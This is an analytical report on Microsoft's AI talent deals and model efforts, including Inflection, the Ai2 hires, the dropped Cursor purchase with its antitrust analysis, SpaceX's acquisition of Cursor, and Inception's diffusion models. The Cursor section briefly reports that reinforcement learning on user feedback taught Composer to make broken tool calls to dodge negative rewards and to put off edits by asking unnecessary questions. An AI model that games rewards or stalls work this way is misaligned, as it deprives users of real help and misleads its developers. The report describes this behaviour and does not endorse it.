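American officials became more critical that year. Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026) quotes a January interview in which Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, announced a closer look at such deals. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, worried that companies might hire scarce researchers just to keep them from competitors, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) reports that in February several senators wrote to the FTC and the Justice Department that the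 deals were mergers in all but name, and that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division called them a "red flag". In March the FTC's top antitrust official went further and said that the deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

Turning that criticism into a rule is difficult. In March the two agencies asked the public for comments on merger reporting, including on unreported deals that work much like mergers, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Another firm, Davis Polk, pointed out that such deals are hard to define. Companies hire people and sign non-exclusive licences every day, and a careless rule would overwhelm the agencies with filings about ordinary business. In February a federal judge in Texas had also struck down the agencies' expanded merger form, and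 the FTC appealed.

Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. He said the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo. He doubted that companies often bought AI startups to shut them down, because strong competition among language models made buyers more likely to want the technology. He advised companies to stop inventing ways around the law, telling them, "You don't need to do this anymore."

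He had a point, at least about the United States. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more permissive climate for technology mergers, in which the agencies cleared or did not challenge a series of large deals. When Microsoft looked for startups that spring, an ordinary purchase was therefore less risky than in 2024, and a repeat of the Inflection deal was more likely to attract attention. Hiring a startup's staff without buying the company was also losing its legal advantage in Europe. The CMA had shown it could review such a deal, and the European Commission was encouraging member states to refer cases below its own thresholds.

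### MAI-1-preview

On 28 August 2025, seventeen months after the Inflection deal, Microsoft presented MAI-1-preview, the first text model from Suleyman's division, and MAI-Voice-1, a speech model that could produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU. Suleyman argued that a company as large as Microsoft needed its own experts who could build the world's best models (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*).

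MAI-1-preview was not one of the strongest models. Microsoft said both models were on par with the top offerings, but Albergotti thought the world was "unlikely to be blown away". Microsoft had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. Suleyman said MAI-1-preview was "punching way above its weight" because his team had chosen its data carefully and wasted little computation on text that taught the model nothing new. Some of the techniques came from the open-source community.

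If Microsoft hired the Inflection team to build a frontier model quickly, the results have been poor. The team had already built a model comparable to many competitors' at Inflection, with far less money. After joining Microsoft, it took 17 months to release a text model, which most customers still could not use in April 2026.

The usual defence is that the contract with OpenAI capped the computation Microsoft could use for training. The cap explains well why the model was modest. Suleyman called it a big limitation, and his team could not have trained at xAI's scale while it applied, however much they knew. The cap explains the delay less well, because a smaller training run normally takes less time. Something else may also have limited the model's size, since Microsoft was still short of computing power for the largest models in April 2026, six months after the new contract.

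A better explanation for the delay is that Microsoft gave the team another job. It told the CMA that the former Inflection employees worked only on AI projects centred on Copilot, which matches what it had told Neowin about why it hired them. Suleyman was responsible for the consumer version of Copilot until March 2026. The division was doing some training, since Holmes reported on a large model called MAI-1 as early as 2024, but it also had a product to run and could use OpenAI's models for it.

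MAI-1-preview is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It shows that the team could take a language model from raw data to release inside Microsoft, but not how well the team would have done with as many chips as its competitors and no other duties. The models Microsoft trained after October 2025, such as MAI-Thinking-1, are a fairer test.

### The superintelligence team

When the contract changed, Suleyman reorganised his division around training. On 6 November 2025 he announced the MAI Superintelligence team, which he would lead. Simonyan and other senior researchers shifted their attention to it. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft AI had been working on "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He told Axios that he was expanding the team and looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities", which suggests he thought the existing group needed more of them.

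The team's stated purpose is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman describes in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He told Axios that such an AI must be "subservient to humans" and keep them "at the top of the food chain". He rejects the idea of a race to AGI and says the team should produce useful systems in health care, energy and AI companions.

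The phrase does not commit Microsoft to going slowly. Suleyman told Axios that he and his colleagues were accelerationists and were pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, because future gains would come from it. He admitted that it was hard to decide when and how a system should learn on its own. Axios pointed out that extra safeguards could make Microsoft's models more expensive or less efficient than those of less careful competitors.

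The slogan also has a more commercial reading. Semafor argued that Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it came with superhuman reliability, so a company that sells AI to businesses wants much the same thing as people who worry about AI safety. Controllable AI is easier to sell to a bank or a hospital. This reading is plausible, and it fits what the team did under its next leader.

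### The hires from Ai2

That leader was Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher who had run Ai2 since July 2023. Before that, he co-founded Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinout that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and then led machine learning work at Apple. Ai2 announced his departure on 12 March 2026. Later that month, GeekWire reported that he was joining Suleyman's organisation along with Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and Sophie Lebrecht, who had been Ai2's chief operating officer. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their faculty positions at the University of Washington.

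GeekWire later found that the group was larger, with at least ten people having moved to Microsoft, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they had joined the superintelligence team and were working on its core mission and on post-training.

Their best-known work at Ai2 was OLMo, a family of open language models whose development Hajishirzi co-led. Ai2 published the training data, code and evaluation tools along with the models' weights, so that outsiders could inspect a model and rebuild it from scratch. Many companies release only the weights. Krishna led the work on Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. According to Suleyman, Ai2 released more than 100 models in a single year under Farhadi.

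Microsoft could have used much of what Ai2 published without hiring anyone, which may be why GeekWire's reports mention no licence like the one Inflection sold. But Ai2 could not publish the judgement its researchers had acquired from running hundreds of experiments, such as a sense of which data improve a model and which promising ideas fail. The researchers had also learned to do a lot with a small budget, which was useful to a company short of chips. Their habit of documenting every source of data also suits Suleyman's rule against opaque data.

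The Ai2 researchers lacked experience at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier. Ai2's funding had also become less certain. Its main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of the late Paul Allen, who co-founded both Microsoft and Ai2, was replacing its annual grant with funding for individual proposals. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was expected to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the foundation said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the foundation was still developing its own strategy.

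Ai2 lost the core of the OLMo team as well as its chief executive and chief operating officer. Hajishirzi was also one of the lead investigators on a five-year, $152 million project, backed by the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science. The project continues under Noah Smith, who stayed. It brought a new computing cluster online that spring. Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said that Ai2 had the people to carry on and would emphasise longer-term research, open models and scientific applications. The departures may hurt researchers elsewhere more than they hurt Ai2, because those researchers could study and reuse everything the team made. Farhadi told GeekWire in August that he was still a strong advocate of open source, but Microsoft seemed to have no plans to open-source its frontier models soon.

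By then Farhadi was head of the superintelligence team, five months after joining Microsoft. Asked about AGI, which Microsoft had negotiated for the right to pursue less than a year earlier, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He said that the next contests in AI would be about cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment, rather than larger models that beat others on benchmarks. His priority was high-quality models, both for general use and for particular fields. Microsoft was developing a medical model with the Mayo Clinic, for example, using the clinic's own data.

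This position is slightly awkward for the person who has to deliver a state-of-the-art model by 2027, since cheap specialised models would not meet that goal. But Farhadi had not given up on general models, and a company that sells to businesses has good reasons to talk about cost.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Ai2 group has contributed. When Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 in June, the first of the group had been there about ten weeks. That was enough time to help with post-training, but they probably arrived too late to shape the base model. They had longer to work on the models that followed in the autumn, as part of a team of several hundred that also included recruits from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

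### Cove and the price of talent

Microsoft has also hired whole teams for work that has little to do with training models. In March 2026 it hired the staff of Cove, a startup founded by three Google Maps veterans. Cove had built a shared visual workspace where people could work with AI agents and make small applications, instead of typing into a chat window. Its product shut down on 1 April, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Hires Team Behind Sequoia-Backed AI Startup Cove*.

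Cove's team has software design skills that Copilot can use, but no experience of pre-training. They might make a Microsoft model more pleasant to work with, or attract users whose activity later helps to train one. Microsoft did not disclose what it paid, but Cove had raised $6 million in its first funding round, so the deal was probably tiny compared with Inflection's.

Most public figures for the price of AI researchers are for groups. The $650 million Microsoft paid comes to about $9.3 million for each of Inflection's 70 employees, before any salary or shares from Microsoft. This average is misleading because the 70 included designers, recruiters and administrators, and Microsoft probably would not have paid as much without Suleyman and Simonyan. The CMA confirms that AI developers offer large pay packages to attract skilled staff, but it removed the value of Microsoft's offers from its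 decision.

Prices rose after that. According to LexisNexis's report, Meta spent $15 billion on the deal that brought it the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The sum also bought a large minority stake, so it greatly overstates the price of hiring one person. Ferguson told MLex that acqui-hires in Silicon Valley used to involve a handful of engineers and little money, and that the billion-dollar versions made him nervous.

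The Inflection deal was still cheap for Microsoft, at less than 1% of the more than $100 billion it has spent on its partnership with OpenAI. Even if the team had only given Microsoft a credible alternative to OpenAI, it could have been worth that much in the 2025 negotiations, although there is no evidence that OpenAI saw it as one.

### Scaling or research

The Inflection hires also affected who makes decisions about AI research at Microsoft, and not everyone there was happy with the result. John Langford, a machine learning researcher, helped set up AI Frontiers in 2023, a group of about 50 people within Microsoft Research. Microsoft moved the group into MAI in early September 2026. Langford (2026) recounts in *The End of AI Frontiers* that he had left by November, and that every other founding member of the group's leadership seemed to have chosen to leave too.

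Langford complains that the former Inflection staff who lead MAI believe in scaling and are "aggressively not research". By scaling he means making models larger with known methods, so that most of the remaining effort goes into collecting and refining data. His group had worked on new methods, including the Full Bandwidth Transformer, which makes a model reuse its own internal results to get more out of the same parameters. Langford says experiments at ByteDance suggest that a variant could match a model twice its size. If that held for the largest models, it could save a great deal on training and running them, but Langford could not get MAI to consider his group's ideas seriously.

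Langford is describing a dispute he lost, and MAI's leaders would no doubt describe it differently. Suleyman had said he wanted more fundamental researchers, and then put Farhadi, who came from a research institute, in charge of the superintelligence team. Langford also concedes the other side's best argument, that returns from scaling are far more predictable than returns from research. A company with a target year and new data centres on the way might reasonably prefer scaling.

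Still, his account is first-hand and specific, and it is relevant to the startups Microsoft considered in 2026. A team that knows how to gather data and run large training jobs would fit easily into the division he describes, but a startup whose main asset is an unusual technique would have to persuade its leaders to use scarce computing power to test the technique at full scale.

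## Cursor: the purchase Microsoft considered and dropped

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and its strengths in data and post-training would have suited a division that believes in scaling known methods. It suggests the next change as a programmer types. The programmer can also describe a task in ordinary words and have an AI agent edit the files and run the code. Four MIT graduates founded its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, in 2022. They started from a copy of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's own editor, according to PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies.

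### How large Cursor was in spring 2026

Investors valued Cursor at $29 billion in November 2025, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Strikes Potential $60B Deal to Acquire AI Startup Cursor*. By April 2026 it was reportedly raising another $2 billion at a valuation of $50 billion.

Estimates of Cursor's revenue vary. The Financial Times put it above $2 billion a year that spring. In June, Reuters cited company data showing about $2.6 billion from business customers, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026). In *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*, the research firm Sacra estimated $4 billion by May. These are annualised figures, which project recent sales over a full year, so they rise quickly at a fast-growing company.

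Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. In a quotation on Cursor's website, reprinted in The National (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls Cursor a favourite and says that AI now assists all of Nvidia's roughly 40,000 engineers. They may not all use Cursor.

Cursor was vulnerable because it bought many of its models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the competing agents Claude Code and Codex. According to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Claude Code overtook Cursor in revenue in late 2025, and Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority.

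Cursor already had a model of its own, called Composer, but had not built it from scratch. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, says the second version started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. Cursor continued the pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public coding tests. Cursor considered these scores comparable to those of the best systems. By April the company was only beginning to pre-train its own models, according to kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), a commentary on the deal. Cursor's team had therefore proven its skill in the later stages of training, but not in the first and most expensive stage.

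### What Microsoft could have gained

Microsoft has not explained what it wanted from Cursor, but SpaceX, which later bought the company, gave its own reasons in its stock market prospectus. It argued that coding produces structured information and rapid feedback for training models, and that programmers' daily use of Cursor could supply data rich in context.

Cursor had already put this into practice. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trains Tab on records of which suggestions users accept and reject. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for the larger model. Cursor gives users a new version of Composer, turns their responses into rewards and trains the next version on them. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the company can release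 a new version every five hours. With Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Those gains are modest, and the method also taught Composer to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Finding and fixing these behaviors takes experience, which is one reason to want Cursor's team as well as its data. The method also depends on a live product, because the most useful user responses are to the version currently in training. An archive of old sessions, which Microsoft might have licensed, would be less useful.

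A coding product is also a good source of tests for AI models. Cursor built its CursorBench benchmark from its engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the instructions are much shorter. In one example, the user reports a false error message in a couple of sentences, and the agent has to trace it through the code and server logs to a fault in another tool. Companies pay for help with this kind of work, which public benchmarks measure poorly.

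But Microsoft already owned GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and was training models on its users' activity. Cursor would have added more of the same kind of data and a team experienced in using it. Suleyman's ban on distillation would have reduced Cursor's value further. Composer 2 was built on another laboratory's base model, so it could not have become an MAI model trained from scratch. Many of Cursor's records presumably contain code written by Claude or GPT models, and training on that code would be distillation. Microsoft could more easily have used the programmers' own corrections and the sessions with Cursor's models.

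Cursor also could not have helped with Microsoft's shortage of computing power, because it had the same problem. "We've been bottlenecked by compute," Cursor wrote in April. If Microsoft had bought the company, Cursor's researchers would have competed with Suleyman's for the same chips.

### What the unnamed sources said

All the evidence that Microsoft was interested in Cursor comes from anonymous sources. CNBC reported in April, citing two people, that Microsoft had looked at buying the company. Quartz (2026) and Neowin both repeat CNBC's report that Microsoft decided not to bid, and Neowin attributes that detail to one of the two people.

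Four people told Reuters in May about Microsoft's interest in buying Cursor. Three of them said Microsoft backed away because of internal concerns that the deal would not pass regulatory scrutiny, given that it owns GitHub Copilot. Cursor declined to comment. Reuters gave no price and did not describe any offer.

Microsoft very likely considered the purchase, since two news organisations reported it with several sources between them. Its reason for withdrawing is less certain. People close to the company might prefer to say that regulators would have blocked the deal, because that is a more comfortable explanation than a high price or doubts about the product. At $50 billion, Cursor would have cost almost four times what Microsoft had promised to invest in OpenAI.

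The Next Web calls Microsoft "the losing bidder", but CNBC reports that it never bid. The Next Web also presents the contract amendment of 27 April as the trigger for Microsoft's search for startups. That can't be right for Cursor, because Microsoft had dropped the purchase before SpaceX announced its own deal on 21 April. Microsoft may have expected the amendment, but it was considering Cursor while its licence to OpenAI's models was still exclusive.

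### How regulators review a merger between rivals

American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. During the waiting period for government review of a large merger, the buyer may not take over ownership or operations of the other company, according to the *XCL Memorandum Opinion*, which comes from a case in which the government accused oil producers of taking control of another company too early. Microsoft therefore could not have run Cursor as part of its own business until the review ended.

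Regulators first define the market. They imagine that one company controls every product in a proposed market and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small amount, often 5%. If so many customers would switch to an outside product that the increase would be unprofitable, the proposed market is too narrow and has to include that product.

They then measure shares, usually by revenue or use. A common measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

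(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Under guidelines issued in 2023, the American agencies presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market.

The companies can still rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the two products do not compete closely, that new competitors can enter easily, or that strong rivals would keep prices down and quality up. If regulators are not convinced, they can negotiate a remedy, such as the sale of one product, or ask a court to block the deal.

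### Would the purchase have passed?

The best figures for coding tools in early 2026 are revenue estimates. Sacra estimates that Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year in February and Codex $1 billion in January. With Cursor at $2 billion, the three total $5.5 billion. Microsoft does not report Copilot's revenue separately, but even if Copilot earned only $80 million a year, the merger would have raised the index in a market of these four tools by more than 100 points, to far above 1,800.

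If Copilot earned $1 billion (an illustrative figure), Microsoft would have had 46% of the market after the purchase, and the index would have risen by about 950 points to about 3,850. Including smaller coding tools would lower these numbers, but those tools would need combined revenue of more than $3.5 billion to bring Microsoft below 30%. Based on these figures, regulators could probably have presumed that the purchase would harm competition.

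They could have gone further by counting Codex as Microsoft's, as the CMA did with ChatGPT in the Inflection case. That would raise Microsoft's share to about 62%. Counting Codex this way would be harder to defend in 2026, after OpenAI had gained much more freedom, although Microsoft still owned a large stake.

GitHub Copilot and Cursor were also close competitors. Copilot led the field after its release in 2021, until startups such as Cursor overtook it, as Dotan (2025) describes in *Microsoft Fumbled Its Lead in AI Coding*. A regulator could have argued that Microsoft was buying a rival that had overtaken its own product. The case against the deal would have been stronger if the market included only AI code editors, and not agents that programmers run from a command line.

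Microsoft's best answer would have been to point to Claude Code. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and within a year was earning more from it than Cursor earned from its whole business. Sacra says Claude Code moved competition from help inside an editor to agents that do whole tasks, which suggests that customers see the two as substitutes. It also shows that market shares in this business can become outdated within months. Anthropic and OpenAI also had an advantage as suppliers of Cursor's models, because they could offer their own tools without paying another laboratory. Microsoft could have argued that a stronger Cursor, with its own models, was the best way to keep them in check.

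That is a good argument, but the successful newcomers were two of the world's leading AI laboratories, and few other companies could have done the same. Their success is better evidence that Microsoft would have faced strong competition than that anyone can enter the market.

American politics gave Microsoft some reason for optimism. By summer the FTC had only two commissioners, and WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Decision to Close Its Investigation in IonQ/SkyWater* (2026) describes how their split vote let a $1.8 billion technology deal go ahead in July. The agencies were also willing to settle cases, but Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that they preferred the sale of a business to promises about conduct. Microsoft would probably not have wanted to sell Copilot to buy Cursor. A promise to keep offering other companies' models in Cursor would have required less of Microsoft,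 but the agencies would have been less likely to accept it.

In 2023 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision. It rejected Microsoft's offer of ten-year contracts to keep *Call of Duty* available on competing platforms. One of its objections was that it would have to police the contracts (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft eventually completed a revised deal, 21 months after announcing the original one. If a purchase of Cursor announced in spring 2026 had taken as long, it would have closed in early 2028.

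The doubts Reuters reported were reasonable, even though Microsoft might well have won. The delay alone would have been a serious problem for a company that wanted a frontier model by 2027. A hire-and-license deal like Inflection's might have been quicker, but it would not have brought over the users who made Cursor's data valuable.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

With xAI's clusters, SpaceX had far more computing power than Cursor could rent. On 21 April it announced a deal under which it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). Cursor dropped its funding round, which surprised the prospective investors.

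SpaceX and Cursor immediately began training models together. SpaceX provided GPU clusters, and Cursor contributed staff, data, code and prompts. PitchBook thought SpaceX would abandon the purchase if the resulting model disappointed.

Accounts differ on what that would have cost SpaceX. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) cites unnamed people who described a $10 billion breakup fee in cash. Fortune (2026) found a $1.5 billion termination fee in SpaceX's prospectus. Both could be correct if the rest of the $10 billion was payment for the joint work.

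SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and had 30 days to decide on the purchase, but agreed to it on 16 June, after two trading days. The deal closed on 14 August, and SpaceX paid almost no cash. Its filing shows that Anysphere's shares converted into rights to 389,289,254 SpaceX shares. Nordqvist calculates that these and a smaller number for vested staff awards equalled about 3% of SpaceX's shares.

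Regulators approved SpaceX's purchase of Cursor within two months of the agreement, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. This is weak evidence of whether they would have approved a purchase by Microsoft, because SpaceX's AI had few business customers. If Cursor had 30% of the market and SpaceX 1%, the merger would have raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by only 60 points.

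The joint work soon produced Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model beat Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower reasoning settings on an independent index of coding agents. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at full effort. SpaceX and Cursor then released Grok 4.6, a jointly trained model, two days before the deal closed. These results suggest that Cursor's team and data could help a larger company build competitive models. It is unclear from them how much of the improvement came from Cursor's methods and how much from SpaceX's chips, which Microsoft could not have matched that spring.

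## Inception: talks over a different kind of language model

SpaceX was also interested in Inception, the other startup that Reuters named as a possible purchase for Microsoft. Inception was far smaller than Cursor, and its main asset was the technique behind its diffusion language models. These draft many tokens at once and then revise them, while most language models write one token at a time.

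Professors Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of UCLA and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell founded Inception in 2024, and Ermon is now its chief executive, according to the Chinese news report *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (IT之家, 2026). The company released its first model, Mercury, in February 2025 and raised $50 million in seed funding late that year. Menlo Ventures led the round, and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy also invested, according to Ermon's *The Next Step for dLLMs*. Reuters reports that Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part, so Microsoft had a financial interest in Inception before it considered buying the company. Some of Inception's staff had come from Microsoft AI, according to the company's *When Every Millisecond Matters*.

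### How a diffusion model learns to write

A standard, or autoregressive, language model must run once for every token it generates and cannot change earlier tokens.

Diffusion comes from image generation. Developers add random noise to pictures and train a model to remove it, and the trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Text is harder to treat this way, because nobody can blur a word slightly. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, explain the most common solution among open models, which is to hide words instead. Training works like this:

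1. Software takes a passage of real text and picks a masking rate *t* at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a blank with probability *t*. At *t* = 0.5, about half the passage disappears.
3. The model predicts the missing tokens from whatever text remains on both sides of each gap.
4. Software compares the predictions with the original and adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

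Over many passages and masking rates, training maximises the average of

(1/t) × log p(x | z)

where x is the original passage, z is the version with blanks, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct missing tokens. Dividing by *t* stops heavily masked passages from dominating just because they contain more gaps. Since the masking rate varies, the model learns to complete a nearly finished text and also to begin one from almost nothing.

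To write an answer, the model starts with a draft made entirely of blanks and predicts every token at once. The software keeps the predictions the model is most confident in, leaves the other positions blank and runs the model again. This repeats until no blanks are left, and the model has more text to work from on each pass.

This method has a weakness because the model chooses the tokens within a pass independently. If both "she sells" and "they sell" would fit, it may combine them into "she sell". In the simplest version the mistake is permanent, because the software never changes a token it has kept. Developers therefore let the software blank out doubtful tokens again, or use random tokens instead of blanks, so that the model can revise any position at any time. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, starts from random tokens.

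A fixed-length draft also doesn't suit answers of unknown length. Most current diffusion models use diffusion within a block of text but finish each block before starting the next, in the usual left-to-right order. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens.

### Why fewer steps save less time than they seem to

To write a 256-token answer, a standard model needs 256 steps, one after another, while a diffusion model that refines the whole draft 16 times needs only 16. The gain in speed is less than sixteenfold because each of those 16 steps processes all 256 positions and so takes longer.

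It does not take 256 times longer, though. When a standard model serves one person, it spends most of its time moving parameters from memory to the processor, which then does very little with them. A diffusion model uses this spare capacity to work on the whole block. In a mixture of experts, the chip still has to fetch more sub-networks for a block than for a single token, because different tokens need different ones. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, gives an average of about 84 sub-networks per layer for a block of 256 tokens, compared with 8 for a single token.

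Google found that a DiffusionGemma step took 3.2 times as much chip time as a step of Gemma 4, the standard model from which it made DiffusionGemma. At that ratio, the gain in the example is

256 ÷ (16 × 3.2) = 5

or five times the speed instead of sixteen.

DiffusionGemma does somewhat better because it usually needs only about 12 refinements per block. On one H100 chip it generated 1,456 tokens a second, 7.1 times as many as Gemma 4. (Overheads that both models share reduce the actual difference between their steps to about 2.8 times.) But speculative decoding can also speed up standard models by having a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them together. Against Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, DiffusionGemma's advantage fell to 4.8 times.

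The advantage shrinks further when many people use a model at once. A standard model can then fetch its parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token, which uses up the spare capacity. Diffusion does more arithmetic per token, since every token passes through the model about 13 times, and under heavy load that extra arithmetic slows it down. In Google's tests, standard models began to produce more text in total than diffusion at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google's team had not tuned DiffusionGemma for such loads, and expects diffusion to do relatively well with long documents and agents' long histories, which a standard model must reread for every token. Even so, diffusion might not reduce costs for a company like Microsoft that serves huge numbers of requests, though it would give customers faster replies.

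DiffusionGemma also performs worse than Gemma 4. It scored 69.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026), compared with 88.3 for Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 73.2, compared with 82.3. When Google made DiffusionGemma write one token at a time, its mathematics score rose to 84.2, so most of the drop in mathematics came from writing in parallel rather than from the retraining.

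### How fast and how good Mercury is

Inception has advertised about the same speed for every version of Mercury. Ermon's *Introducing Mercury, the World's First Commercial-Scale Diffusion Large Language Model* puts the speed of the first version, a small model, at more than 1,000 tokens a second on H100 chips. Inception's *Mercury* entry in Microsoft's online model catalogue compares the model's quality with that of GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, citing measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

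Outside researchers found that the first Mercury had trouble when tokens depended closely on each other. *ParallelBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that write in parallel, includes simple tasks such as reversing a list, which Mercury did perfectly. Mercury did much worse at making a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, although this was easier for most models that write one token at a time. A model that fills several cells at once can easily put the same symbol in two of them. Training can correct this, at least for a narrow task. DiffusionGemma at first solved no Sudoku puzzles, which are Latin squares with an extra rule, but solved 84% after a little more training.

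Inception's *Mercury-2*, also in Microsoft's catalogue, gives a speed of about 1,000 tokens a second for Mercury 2, the first version that could reason before answering. Google's team measured 600 when it used the model through a public service. The service may have been busy, and Google has a competing product, but 600 is closer to what an ordinary customer would have got.

In Google's quality tests, Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on the mathematics problems and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, slightly above Gemma 4 on both. It scored 75.2 on GPQA Diamond, seven points below Gemma 4, and was 16 points behind on a set of especially hard reasoning tasks. Anyone can download this version of Gemma 4, which has about 25 billion parameters, under 4 billion of them active. Mercury 2 was therefore about as capable as a good small model, and about twice as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding.

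The next two versions improved on this. In *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, Ermon reported a speed of 1,107 tokens a second and a 40% rise in intelligence over Mercury 2, and compared the new model with the low-cost products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Inception launched Mercury 3 on 19 October 2026. *Diffusion at Scale*, its launch announcement, reports a speed of 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and better results than both on a range of benchmarks.

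One early customer, TinyFish, tried Mercury 3 on 50 live web-navigation tasks. The model completed half of them, which TinyFish said was significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model in general. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error on Mercury 3's score is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the result is only an encouraging sign for this one use.

Inception compares its best model, Mercury 3, with Luna and Haiku, the cheapest models in their families. OpenAI and Anthropic sell those models for simple, high-volume work. Inception had not built a frontier model by the time Nvidia's interest became public.

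### Whether diffusion works at the largest sizes

AI researchers told Reuters in May that diffusion could be unpredictable and that it was unclear whether the method could produce very large models. Inception's later model, Mercury 3, has more than 40 times the parameters of the first Mercury and scores about three times as high across standard benchmarks. The company concluded that "text diffusion scales".

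Diffusion does scale to some extent, but Inception started small. Mercury 3 could have the 10 trillion parameters that Reuters reported for the largest models in development only if the first Mercury had about 250 billion, which is not small. Inception has not published either model's parameter count. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, suspects that the count is low and would invite unfavourable comparisons, but thinks diffusion could match frontier models within a year.

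Kuleshov is more cautious than his company's marketing. In October, the month Mercury 3 came out, he and four Cornell colleagues wrote in a survey that diffusion had not yet been scaled to the parameters, computation and data of frontier models. The largest open diffusion language model they list has 100 billion parameters. Another survey, *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), describes the effects of scaling as far less understood for diffusion models than for standard ones. Neither survey shows that diffusion fails at large sizes, and nobody had published a test at those sizes.

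Smaller experiments suggest that diffusion models take far more computation to train than standard models, which would make diffusion hard to choose for a laboratory short of chips. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), which Kuleshov co-wrote, reviews these experiments. In the first, a masked diffusion model needed 16 times as much computation as a standard model to predict text equally well. For models that start from random tokens, *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) put the figure at 23 times. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, 16 times as much computation would be enough to train a standard model four times as large on four times as much data.

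Kuleshov and his co-authors substantially reduced the figure of 16, and describe pre-training a diffusion model as far cheaper than people had assumed. This progress is relevant, although one of them has a large financial interest in the answer. They also write in their review that when developers have limited data and train on it repeatedly, a masked diffusion model eventually overtakes a standard one, possibly because the gaps in the text are different each time. That could appeal to Microsoft, given Suleyman's rules on data, but repeated training also takes more of the computing power Microsoft was short of.

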